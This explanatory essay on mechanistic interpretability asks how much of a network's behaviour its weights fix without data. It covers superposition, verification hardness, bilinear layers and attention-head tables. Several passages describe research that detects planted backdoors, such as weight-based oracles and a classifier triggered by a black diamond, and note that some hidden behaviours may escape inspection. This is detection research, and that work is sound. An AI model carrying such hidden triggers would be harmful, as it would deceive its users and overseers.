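# Can a neural network be understood from its weights alone?

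## What the weights fix and what a distribution adds

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers choose the layout of the arithmetic, called the architecture, and an automatic procedure called training sets the constants in it. Training adjusts these constants repeatedly until the network does well on a large collection of examples. The constants are the network's parameters, loosely called its weights. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*).

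Someone who has a network's weights and architecture can compute its output for any input, and so has, in principle, complete information about the function from inputs to outputs. Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers still don't understand networks, even though they can measure every quantity inside one exactly and repeat every experiment perfectly. Interpretability research tries to provide that understanding, mostly by running example inputs through a network and studying the values that appear inside. Some researchers work from the weights instead, and their strongest claim is that a model's behaviour can be determined from its parameters without any data. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) come close to doing this in *Weight Oracles*. They trained a language model to answer questions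 about small networks from the raw weights, without running test inputs through the networks.

Whether the claim holds depends on what "behaviour" means, and on what the reader of the weights may know besides the weights.

### The parts of a network

The smallest part is the unit, or neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function to produce its activation. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in an earlier draft of their textbook, call the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), perhaps the most common choice of function. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Training sets the biases too, and "weights" usually refers to both.

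Units that take the same inputs in parallel form a layer. Their weights form a matrix with one row per unit, and their activations become the inputs of the next layer. A stack of such layers is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. After training, the weights stay the same for every input. Activations exist only while the network processes an input, and they differ from one input to the next.

The loss measures how far a network's outputs are from the desired ones, averaged over the training examples. Training repeatedly calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, then makes that change. The training distribution is how often each possible input appears among the examples. Because the loss is an average over that distribution, mistakes on inputs that never appear don't affect it.

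A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The standard architecture is the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe component by component. An embedding matrix supplies a vector (a list of numbers) for each input token. That vector starts the residual stream, a running sum at each position in the text to which every later layer adds its result. Attention layers carry information between positions. For each position, they compute proportions over that position and the earlier ones, and add up information from those positions in these proportions. The proportions depend on the input, so they are activations, even though they are often called "attention weights". MLP layers work on each position separately. Finally, an unembedding matrix turns the last vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax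 function converts the scores into probabilities.

The weights of such a network are matrices of numbers that depend on a choice of axes, called a basis. In an MLP layer the neurons make a natural basis, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream has no such preferred basis. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) note in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that one could rotate it, and rotate all the matrices that interact with it to match, without changing what the model does. Two sets of weights can therefore look quite different and compute the same function, and a single entry of one of these matrices means little by itself. The product of one layer's output matrix and a later layer's input matrix is more stable, because the rotations cancel. Elhage and colleagues call the entries of this product virtual weights, and they describe the direct linear effect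 of the earlier layer on the later one.

Researchers usually want a basis of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, typically as a direction in activation space. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the examples "is written in French" and "mentions a dog". In the simplest model, the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A space with m dimensions can hold at most m directions that are all perpendicular to one another. Representing more than m features is called superposition. It makes some directions overlap, so reading one feature also picks up others.

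How much this hurts depends on the inputs. Suppose two features share one dimension, with the first raising its value and the second lowering it. Applying a ReLU to that value recovers the first feature perfectly when the second is absent, but fails when both are present. Shi and colleagues score recovery by the share of a feature's variance that a decoder reproduces, with 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a constant guess. In this one-dimensional case, the ReLU decoder's score approaches 1 as the features become rarer, while the best linear decoder gets 1/2. Because the score is an average over a distribution of feature values, whether a layer "stores" a feature on this definition depends partly on how often features occur, alone and together. Superposition also affects the weights between features, and in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard these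 effects as a central obstacle to reasoning about a whole model, as opposed to a single example.

### Three meanings of behaviour

A single unit with two inputs can show what a distribution adds. Each input is 0 or 1, and the unit computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). Both weights are 1 and the bias is −1, the values Jurafsky and Martin give for logical AND. Only the pair (1, 1) gives a nonzero output. The table shows the output for each pair and how often that pair occurs under three distributions. In all three, each input on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

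| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 − 1 | Output | Independent bits | Bits always equal | Bits never both 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Average output** | | | | **1/4** | **1/2** | **0** |

In one sense, the unit's behaviour is the column headed "Output". The weights determine that column completely, so no fact about the data can change it.

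In another sense, behaviour is the pattern over the inputs that occur. In this sense, the unit behaves differently in each of the three right-hand columns. On independent bits it acts as an AND gate. On equal bits it copies its input, so an observer could not distinguish it from a wire. On bits that are never both 1, it always outputs 0. The average output equals the probability that both bits are 1, which depends on their joint distribution and cannot be found from the weights. Knowing how often each bit is 1 is not enough either. Each bit is 1 half the time in every column, and under that condition the average output can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2.

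The input distribution also determines which weights matter. If the bits are never both 1, one can delete the unit without changing anything downstream. If they are always equal, one can replace the weights 1 and 1 with 2 and 0 without changing the output, and nothing in such data would favor either pair during training. Jurafsky and Martin also use this unit in a small network for exclusive-or (XOR), the function that is 1 when exactly one bit is 1. One hidden unit computes ReLU(x1 + x2), the other is the AND unit, and the output unit subtracts twice the AND unit's value from the first unit's value. This subtraction makes the output 0 when both bits are 1. On data where that case never occurs, the XOR network gives the same outputs as a network that adds its inputs.

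"AND" depends less on the data than "copy" does, because it covers all four rows of the table and "copy" covers only two. But "AND" still assumes that the inputs are bits. The unit accepts any pair of real numbers, and for the pair (3, 0) it returns 2, which no logic gate does. Whether its inputs are bits depends on whatever feeds it. Theoretical work on superposition states assumptions of this kind openly. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) starts with a circuit that takes m bits and computes the AND of every pair, which gives 4,950 outputs for 100 bits, and analyzes when a single-layer network can emulate it. The construction is for sparse inputs, in which only a limited number of the bits are 1 at a time.

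The remaining sense concerns what the output is about. Suppose x1 is 1 when a sentence is in French and x2 is 1 when it mentions a dog. The unit then detects French sentences about dogs. If the inputs come from a smoke sensor and a heat sensor instead, the same unit is part of a fire alarm. Even the logical function depends on how the values are read. If 0 means true and 1 means false for both the inputs and the output, the same four rows are the truth table for OR. *Distill*'s article *Visualizing Weights* argues that this is the hard part of interpretability, since anyone can observe every weight and activation but it is difficult to determine what the values represent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following earlier philosophical work, require among other things that activations correlate with a property before they count as representing it. Correlation again depends on the distribution of inputs.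 The unit's output carries full information about x1 when the two bits are always equal, and none when they are never both 1.

### Four levels of access

Researchers can use different amounts of information besides the weights to interpret a network, and people who argue about whether the weights are enough often don't distinguish between these cases.

The lowest level is a strict reading, which uses only the weights and the architecture. According to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), WeightWatcher does this by using spectral properties of the weight matrices (roughly, how strongly each matrix stretches different directions) to predict how well a network will generalise, without training or test data. For the AND unit, a strict reading gives the formula and therefore the output for any pair of numbers.

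Weight Oracles, a system built by Kabra and colleagues, also examines only the weights of its target, but it first learns from other networks. They trained it on about 4,400 small transformers with ten kinds of deliberate defect. They then tested it on toy transformers of about 2,000 parameters with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants and a particular trigger switches on. No backdoored network had appeared in its training. On the kind of backdoor it detected best, it gave a backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a clean one about 93% of the time; across four kinds of attack, the figure was 81%. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that the system detects statistical traces of a backdoor, not the mechanism that carries out the attack.

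The same work includes an earlier language model trained to simulate small transformers from their weights, with ordinary code handling the nonlinear steps. It reached 99% accuracy on networks it had not seen. Starting the oracle from this simulator made it worse at finding backdoors across the four attacks, with a score of 73% instead of 81%. Learning to compute a network's output on a given input helped with some questions about the paths that information takes through attention, but it did not give the oracle a general ability to say what was wrong with a network.

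A labelled reading adds knowledge of what the inputs and outputs stand for. The clearest case is a transformer with no layers between embedding and unembedding, which Elhage and colleagues use as a first example. Multiplying its two matrices gives a table with a score for every pair of current and next token. One needs the vocabulary to know which row stands for "Barack" and which column stands for "Obama".

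In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) work at this level on a much larger model, the image half of CLIP. CLIP maps pictures and text into a shared space. They break the matrix through which an attention head passes information into its main directions, and match each direction to a short combination of phrases from a list. One direction matched "pink red", "red telephone" and other phrases for red things. They call the method "fully data-free". It runs without any images, but it needs the list of phrases and CLIP's text encoder to place them in the shared space. It also doesn't show how much the model uses a direction. They acknowledge in a footnote that this also depends on the attention scores and on how well the incoming tokens line up with what the head picks out.

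The next kind of reading, one with a stated distribution, adds a formula for how often each input occurs but still runs no inputs through the network. If the bits are fair and independent, for example, we can work out on paper that the AND unit's average is 1/4. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for whole networks, assuming the inputs follow a bell-curve (Gaussian) distribution. The accuracy of the answer depends on how well the formula describes the actual inputs. Two bits require only four probabilities, but nobody has a comparable formula for the text that people type into a language model.

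To read a network with samples, one runs example inputs through it and records what happens. With a thousand draws of independent fair bits, the AND unit's average would typically be within 0.014 of the true value, with no need for a formula. The unit would never turn on in any number of draws from the third distribution. Weight-based methods can also use samples, because the term describes what a method explains and doesn't restrict the evidence it uses. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) proposes a short explanation of when each nonzero weight should be active, in a transformer with only tens of thousands of such weights, and then checks the explanation on fresh data. Gentile and colleagues' discussion of weight-based interpretability likewise includes earlier methods that use data to split up a network's weights.

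### Which inputs

A reader who uses a distribution has to say which one. The training distribution shaped the weights. The deployment distribution describes the inputs the network receives in use, and it may differ from the training distribution and keep changing. Both cover only a small part of the set of all possible inputs, and that set doesn't specify how often each input occurs. The toy transformers that Kabra and colleagues simulated accept sequences of four tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000, so each has a trillion possible inputs, far more than anyone would ordinarily test.

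The standard for understanding a network depends on whether it applies to all possible inputs or only to a distribution of them. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, connect understanding with the ability to predict a network's behaviour even on arbitrary inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation's faithfulness "over some data distribution", as how closely the intermediate values it predicts match the network's own on inputs from that distribution. Backdoors are a practical reason to consider all inputs, because samples of ordinary use will normally miss the trigger.

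Suppose an engineer trains a unit to copy the shared value of two bits, x1 and x2, that are always equal in the training data. ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and ReLU(x1) both reach zero loss, and "it copies x1" is a faithful explanation of either on that data. If the unit is then used on independent bits, the explanation remains true for ReLU(x1), but for ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) it is wrong on the input (1, 0), a quarter of all cases. The engineer could have found out which unit training had produced by looking at the weights, but not by testing it on training samples. Predicting that (1, 0) would occur, however, would have required information about the inputs that the weights don't contain.

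## Reading a network as one reads a program

An engineer can tell ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) from ReLU(x1) at a glance. The case for inspecting much larger networks in the same way rests on a comparison with software:

1. A network's weights and architecture determine its output for every input, just as a program's code does.
2. People can understand a program by reading its code.
3. So people can understand a network by reading its weights.

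The first premise is true by construction. The second is true of many programs, though their readers usually know things that aren't in the code. The conclusion also requires weights to share the properties that make code readable, and most of the disagreement is about whether they do.

### Parameters as compiled code

Chris Olah compares a neural network to a compiled computer program in an informal note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). The parameters correspond to the compiled program, which is a list of instructions for a processor. The architecture corresponds to the processor, the activations to the contents of memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable. Programmers can often work out what a compiled program does without its source code, and Olah hopes researchers can do the same for networks. *Can an LLM Actually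 Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* makes the same comparison for a language model that receives only a network's weights, as text.

In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah points out that engineers write source code and then compile it, whereas training turns an objective directly into parameters. A network therefore has no source code to recover. Researchers have to write it themselves, and a readable version may not exist.

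His main reason for reading parameters anyway is the number of possible inputs. A function of 100 bits has about 10^30 possible inputs, and each further bit doubles the number, so nobody can understand the function by going through them all. A programmer can read the code instead, which describes the function in far less space. A network's parameters are also a finite description of its function, however long.

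Olah argues that limiting the analysis to realistic inputs, an idea he says he was once invested in, doesn't help enough. These are a tiny part of all possible inputs, but they still vary in too many ways: starting from any photograph, one can imagine any object entering the frame from any side. This is a good reason not to rely on examples alone, but it doesn't show that one can understand the weights without facts about the inputs, because the AND unit's weights don't determine whether it acts as a gate, a wire or a constant on the data it receives.

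Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, agree that the weights describe a network completely but doubt that having them is enough to understand it. Someone with the weights, they write, still can't say how the network recognises a cat except by pointing to the weights. They think meaningful understanding needs a compact description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to play it unbeatably. Nobody has a comparably short set of rules for playing Go well, and any small set leaves out a lot of what a strong player uses. Lillicrap and Kording expect networks with broad abilities to be at least as hard to compress, because the world is full of facts that follow from no general rule. For instance, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them.

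In their view, the compact part is the architecture, the loss and the learning rule, which together can take fewer than 100 lines of code. The rest comes from the training data. One can point to a dataset but can't communicate its contents so that another person grasps them as a whole.

Part of this dispute is about whether an explanation has to be short to count as understanding. Olah agrees that nobody should expect a short explanation of a large network, but he notes that operating systems are also very large and that people often understand them eventually. They do so piece by piece, without holding the whole system in mind. The recipe leaves out things one might want to know about a particular network. For example, someone who knows only the recipe can't tell whether training on equal bits produced ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) or ReLU(x1).

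Lillicrap and Kording limit their conclusion to "at least for the moment" and say they would change their minds if there were an intermediate language in which people could write a strong image classifier or Go player directly, without training. No method in this section comes near that standard, although several give exact accounts of small networks or of parts of larger ones.

### Questions without a quick answer

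Understanding a program includes being able to answer questions about it, such as whether any input leads to a certain output. For networks this can be very hard, even for someone who understands every unit. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. A proposed input is easy to check by running the network on it. But a method that always found such an input quickly, or showed that none exists, could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution.

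The proof translates a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Each variable becomes an input of 0 or 1. The network computes "not x" as 1 − x, and the "or" of three values as

1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3).

If all three values are 0, this gives 0, and otherwise it gives 1. The last unit adds up the n clauses, so its value is n only when all of them are true. Deciding whether the output can reach n is therefore the same as solving the puzzle. (Katz and colleagues add further ReLUs to deal with inputs between 0 and 1.) Every unit in this network has simple weights and an obvious meaning, but someone who labels them all correctly still has no quick way to find out whether the output ever reaches n.

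Later work shows that even simple networks can be hard to analyze. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), the same question about a network without nonlinear units reduces to linear programming, which computers solve efficiently. With ReLUs, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that the problem is NP-complete even for networks that are four neurons wide and take a single number between 0 and 1, provided they can be deep. Their construction encodes a list of true and false values in the digits of that number. The problem is easy at a width of one neuron, and widths two and three remain open for such inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) considers an even more basic question, whether a three-layer network ever gives an output other than zero. Under a common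 assumption about the difficulty of 3-SAT, the worst-case time grows roughly as the size of the network raised to a power that increases with the number of inputs.

These results concern the worst case. Katz and colleagues also built a solver and used it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. Each ReLU can be active or inactive, so a naive method might have to check 2^300 combinations. Their solver considers both options for a ReLU only when it has to. It proved, for example, that the system always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away, which no set of test flights could have established for every input in the range.

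Software has the same limitation in a stronger form, since no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever produces a given output. The hardness results are therefore consistent with the analogy. A full description of a network or a program doesn't guarantee that every question about it can be answered in a reasonable time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network can even have behaviours that no efficient inspection will find.

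The results do not favour samples over weights either. Someone who only tests inputs will usually miss a rare one that satisfies the constraints, and can never rule it out. A distribution over inputs lets one ask other questions, such as how often an output occurs. The exact answer can still be too hard to compute. Bournez and colleagues show that counting the inputs with output zero is at least as hard as solving the puzzle, even on a finite set of inputs that one could treat as equally likely. But a thousand random draws from that set would give the proportion to within a few percentage points.

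### Both ends of a weight

Readers of code also rely on knowledge from outside it. Olah's example is the statement y = x + 5, which means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y are. Source code usually has variable names that help. Someone reading compiled code doesn't have those names, but knows the processor's instructions and often the format of the files the program opens.

A weight between two hidden neurons is like a program instruction with two unnamed variables. Its sign shows whether the first neuron excites or inhibits the second, but as *Visualizing Weights* explains, one can't interpret the number in terms of the task until one has identified both neurons. The article does this for InceptionV1, an image classifier, with the help of feature visualization, which generates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. That image serves as the neuron's name. Once the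 neurons are named, the weights into a car-detecting neuron show that it responds to windows above wheels. The method doesn't need a collection of photographs, but it assumes that the inputs are pixels arranged in an image, and it requires running the network on the generated images to name the neurons.

Multiplying the weights of successive layers gives a direct connection between neurons further apart, which could avoid the need to name the neurons in between. This works if the layers between them are linear, but ReLUs can make the result misleading. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals the absolute value of x, so it depends on x everywhere except at zero. But if one ignores the two ReLUs and multiplies the weights, the connection from x to the output is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0.

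*Visualizing Weights* describes the same problem in InceptionV1. Some of its neurons detect boundaries between a finely textured area and a smooth one, whichever side the texture is on. When the weights are multiplied, fine texture two layers earlier appears to have almost no influence on these neurons, because it excites them in some images and inhibits them in others, and the two effects cancel in the product. To find out which effect applies, one needs either a particular image or a description of the possible cases.

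Olah mentions one way around this difficulty. In a few architectures, linearity lets a researcher write every operation in terms of the network's inputs and outputs, which people usually understand already.

### Tables of tokens

The transformers that Elhage and colleagues analyze have this property because they use attention layers without MLP layers. The simplest has no attention layers either, only an embedding and an unembedding, so it is equivalent to a table that scores each possible next token given the current one. The best such table reproduces how often each token follows a given token in the training text. But it doesn't record how often each current token occurs, so we can't calculate the average prediction over a body of text from the table alone.

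A transformer with a single attention layer adds to this table a contribution from each attention head, one of several units in the layer that move information independently of one another. Elhage and colleagues multiply out the matrices and obtain two further tables per head, each with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary:

- The query-key (QK) table gives a score for each pair of current token and earlier token. The softmax function turns the scores of all the tokens in the text so far into the proportions in which the head attends to them.
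- The output-value (OV) table gives the effect of each attended token on the score of each possible next token.

For a given text, the score of a possible next token is its entry in the first table plus, for each head and each token in the text, the attention proportion times the OV entry. Large entries in a head's two tables combine to form what Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram, which consists of an earlier token, the current token, and a next token that becomes more likely. In "keep … in mind", for example, the head attends from "in" back to "keep", which raises the score of "mind".

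This reading also explains a type of mistake. Suppose the same head handles "keep … at bay", so that "at" also attends to "keep", and "keep" also raises the score of "bay". Let the attention be 0.5 in both cases and let both OV entries be 2. Then the head adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the scores of both "mind" and "bay", whether the current token is "in" or "at". It can't raise "in mind" and "at bay" without also raising "in bay" and "at mind", because the OV table doesn't depend on the current token. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights. Someone who saw a model give "keep in bay" a surprisingly high probability would have trouble guessing why.

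All of this assumes that we know which token is which, and sometimes it also requires knowledge of the world. For example, one skip-trigram links an earlier "Israel" and a current token "K" to the next token "nes", which makes sense only to someone who knows that Israel's parliament is the Knesset.

The QK table contains scores, but the proportion of attention that "keep" receives also depends on which other tokens are in the text. A zero in a head's table doesn't show that the head is unsuited to a task, since another head may already attend to the same token and perform that task. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the difficulty of interpreting regression coefficients when variables are correlated. The AND unit's weights could likewise change from 1 and 1 to 2 and 0 when its two bits were always equal.

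Size is another obstacle, since with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has some 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues therefore looked for summary measures, and used the eigenvalues of the OV table to detect copying, in which a token raises its own score. (An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the factor.) By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model mainly copy. The measure isn't conclusive, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own scores. They say they understand the one-layer model the way one understands a giant regression or a large database, in that nothing about the algorithm is mysterious any more, but there is too much of it to keep in one's head.

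A second attention layer weakens the method. Its heads take as input vectors that the first layer has already changed, so their scores depend on where the first layer attended, which varies with the text. One can still write a sum over all the paths through the network, but many of its terms now contain attention proportions. Elhage and colleagues suggest running the model once to record these proportions and then holding them fixed, which makes the scores a linear function of the tokens again. However, the recorded proportions are specific to one text, so this part of the method requires sample text as well as the weights.

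Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, nevertheless applied the OV table to six full-size language models. The largest, Llama-3.1 70B, has 80 layers with 64 heads each. They collected pairs of tokens for 20 relations, such as country and capital. For each head, they measured how often the second token's score was among the highest in the first token's row. If this was true for at least 15% of a relation's pairs, they counted the head as implementing the relation. They ran no text through the model for this part of the work.

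To check the results, the researchers ran prompts such as "This is a document about England" through Llama-3.1 8B and compared each head's output with its score from the weights. For country to capital, the correlation was 0.85. For a word and its last letter, it was 0.67 when the head could attend only to the word itself, and 0.36 when it could also attend to the rest of the prompt. Removing heads gave stronger evidence. In one model, removing the heads identified from the tables lowered accuracy at naming capitals from 97% to 0%, while removing the same number of random heads lowered it only to 95%. Removing the capital heads made almost no difference on control tasks.

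So a table made for a network with one layer often identifies what a head does in a network with dozens. This success for reading weights rests on two assumptions about inputs. The relations came from lists that people supplied, and a head may implement others that nobody listed. Elhelo and Geva also asked a language model to describe each head's most prominent entries, which avoids the lists. The tables also treat each head as if it received plain token embeddings, but in a deep model many earlier layers have added to the vectors it receives. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, identifies a related assumption about outputs as the main limitation of such methods, namely that intermediate vectors lie in the same space as the output vocabulary.

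*Circuit Insights* (2025) shows the limits of this approach for features inside MLP layers. Its method, WeightLens, describes features of the language model Gemma-2-2B by the tokens that the weights connect them to. The features come from transcoders, small networks fitted to recorded activations to imitate a layer, so the method still depends on data. Its descriptions were about as good as, or better than, those based on the inputs that activate a feature most. But the method worked for features that respond to particular tokens and missed those that depend on context, and it could describe few features in one middle layer.

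### Layers that multiply

MLP layers resist this kind of reading because a ReLU's effect depends on whether its input is positive. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid the problem by changing the network. In a bilinear layer, each unit calculates two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them. With weight vectors w and v, the output for the input vector x is

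(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ(w vᵀ)x = xᵀB x.

The matrix B = w vᵀ contains a number for every pair of inputs, and the output is the sum of all products of two inputs, each multiplied by its number. Because x1x2 and x2x1 are the same product, only the average of the two corresponding entries matters. One can therefore replace B by a symmetric matrix without changing the output for any input. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors e1, e2, … with real eigenvalues λ1, λ2, …, and in terms of these the output is

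λ1(e1·x)² + λ2(e2·x)² + …

Each term now depends on one direction in the input, and no term contains a product of two directions.

If w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), the unit computes (x1 + x2)(x1 − x2) = x1² − x2², so its two inputs don't interact. Its matrix B has rows (1, −1) and (1, −1), and the off-diagonal entries make the inputs appear to interact. Averaging those entries, −1 and 1, gives 0 and leaves a diagonal matrix. Its eigenvectors are the two input axes, and its eigenvalues, 1 and −1, are the coefficients of x1² and x2² in the output.

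This describes the unit exactly for every pair of real numbers, but its behavior on actual data also depends on which inputs occur. If each input is 0 or 1, squaring changes nothing and the unit computes x1 − x2. If each input is 1 or −1, both squares are 1 and the output is always 0, even though the eigenvalues are the same. An eigenvector e contributes, on average, its eigenvalue times the average of (e·x)², so ranking eigenvectors by eigenvalue ranks their contributions correctly only if the inputs vary about equally in all directions.

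To analyze a whole layer, one chooses an output direction, such as the score for the digit 5, and adds up the matrices of all the units, weighting each by its effect on that direction. Pearce and colleagues did this for small classifiers with one bilinear layer, trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for a digit were large. When they displayed the corresponding eigenvectors as images, the strongest for the digit 5 showed its top stroke in two positions, and the next ones showed its bottom curve. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The method assumes that the reader knows which weight belongs to which pixel, because the eigenvectors can't be displayed as images without that information.

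The same pictures revealed faults in classifiers trained without added noise. Some eigenvectors concentrated on isolated pixels near the edge of the image, which are dark in nearly all the training pictures. Pearce and colleagues used this to design patterns that make the classifier misclassify other digits as a chosen one, without running the network. One set of patterns changed only pixels that are active in less than 1% of the samples. Tests on ordinary images would hardly have involved the weights on these pixels, so reading the weights revealed a fault that samples would probably have missed. However, we again need the data to know that those pixels are rarely active.

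Pearce and colleagues also tried a public challenge in which contestants had to discover the hidden rule behind a classifier's labels. The rule depended on whether an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. An earlier solution had required the dataset and a hint. They found a single dominant eigenvector that computed the resemblance. But their method doesn't work on the original network, so they had to train a bilinear one on the same task.

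Language models are harder to read because the inputs and outputs of a middle layer have no names like "pixel" or "digit 5". For names, Pearce and colleagues used features found by sparse autoencoders, which are small networks fitted to recorded activations. In a six-layer bilinear model trained on simple stories, they examined a feature that promotes words like "good" after a negation. The features for negation and for negative words interact strongly and positively with each other but hardly at all with themselves, so both must be present, as in an AND gate. Two eigenvectors dominate, and an estimate from these two alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation. The researchers acknowledge that they picked this example because it was clear. In two larger models, estimates from two eigenvectors had correlations above 0.75 with the activations of most features, counting only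 inputs on which the feature was active.

The weights thus explain exactly how the layer combines features, but the features depend on the data used to train the autoencoders. Pearce and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation for deeper models. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) instead makes the autoencoder itself bilinear, so that researchers can read the shape of its features from its weights. This describes the autoencoder exactly, but researchers still study the original network through its activations.

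Two later works extend the bilinear approach from one layer to several. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) stacked three bilinear layers to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers. They ranked the directions inside each layer by their effect through the whole network, not just within that layer. They could then remove about 70% of the directions without losing accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss. The first two layers turned out to be nearly linear, which analysing each layer by itself had not shown. The network reached 85.4% accuracy, against 87.3% for a comparable one with ReLUs. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to be harder to interpret, and they plan to add the dataset to the analysis to capture the statistics of the inputs.

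Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use attention layers that also consist only of multiplications and additions, which lets them calculate from the weights how similar two networks are. They tested this measure on a language model with two such layers, and on an image classifier with a backdoor that made it label any picture with a small black diamond in the corner as a 9. They compared versions of the classifier from before and after they trained in the backdoor. Outputs on images without the diamond barely distinguished the two groups, with a separation of 0.09. The weight-based measure separated them by 0.24, or by 0.43 when restricted to the score for 9. Outputs on images with the diamond separated them by 0.62, but that test requires already knowing the trigger.

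The measure that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call "data-free" uses no dataset, but it does use a distribution. It equals the similarity of the two networks' outputs averaged over inputs from a standard Gaussian, so in the terms used earlier it is a reading with a stated distribution. A similarity of exactly 1 means that the networks compute the same function on every input, up to a constant positive factor, but any lower score depends on the Gaussian. For example, x1² and x2² have a similarity of 1/3 under it, but they are identical on data where each input is 1 or −1. Photographs and text are far from Gaussian, which can be an advantage because the measure gives weight to inputs that ordinary data would never contain, and a backdoor's trigger may be among them.

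These results apply only to networks built for the purpose. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear language models match standard ones for the same training time and do slightly worse for the same amount of data, so using them may sacrifice little performance. But Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement rules out most leading architectures. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey of this kind of mathematics, lists interpretability among its least developed uses. Training a transformer with mostly zero weights also makes it easier to read, but this too requires a new network.

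### Directions in attention weights

The matrix that an attention head applies to the information it moves is linear in any transformer, so one can analyze it without changing the architecture. Gentile and colleagues do this for CLIP's image model with the singular value decomposition. It writes the matrix as a sum of simple operations, each with a direction u that the head reads, a direction v that it writes, and a singular value σ that says how strongly it maps one to the other. For an incoming vector x, the head passes on

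σ1(u1·x)v1 + σ2(u2·x)v2 + …

Each head they examined has 64 such pairs. The phrases that name the writing directions come from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday concepts, and the procedure favors phrases that are close in meaning. One direction was labeled "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". The phrases for another described pairs of things, such as "two girls" and "two credit cards".

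The list of phrases limits how good the names can be. Even with 50 phrases, some directions didn't match any combination well, and Gentile and colleagues suspect that these partly encode information with no everyday meaning. Still, replacing the last layer's directions with their approximations barely changed CLIP's accuracy on several sets of images.

The strongest evidence that the names are right comes from editing the model. Gentile and colleagues used a set of bird photographs in which the background often misleads, for example a water bird in front of a forest. They set the singular values of all directions with background-related names to zero. Accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from 47.9% to 70.6%, while zeroing the same number of randomly chosen singular values lowered it to 45.1%. An earlier method that names whole heads from their activations on a large image collection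 reached 68.0%. The edit used no images, but it relied on knowing that backgrounds are misleading in this collection. In a collection where backgrounds are a reliable clue, the same edit could lower accuracy.

In the formula, a direction's contribution depends on the incoming vector's component along the reading direction as well as on the singular value. Suppose one direction has a singular value of 10 and another has a singular value of 1. If incoming vectors typically have a component of 0.01 along the first reading direction and 1 along the second, the first contributes 0.1 and the second 1. Sorting by singular value would rank them wrongly, and correcting the order requires knowing which vectors actually reach the head.

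## Weights between features that rarely or never occur together

Even someone who knew all of a network's features and their directions would have trouble interpreting the connections between them. Layers communicate through the residual stream, which usually has far fewer dimensions than there are things to connect. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that Llama 3 8B has to compute scores for more than 128,000 tokens from a stream with 4,096 dimensions. With so few dimensions, directions overlap, so most pairs of features have a nonzero virtual weight between them, including pairs that never occur on the same input.

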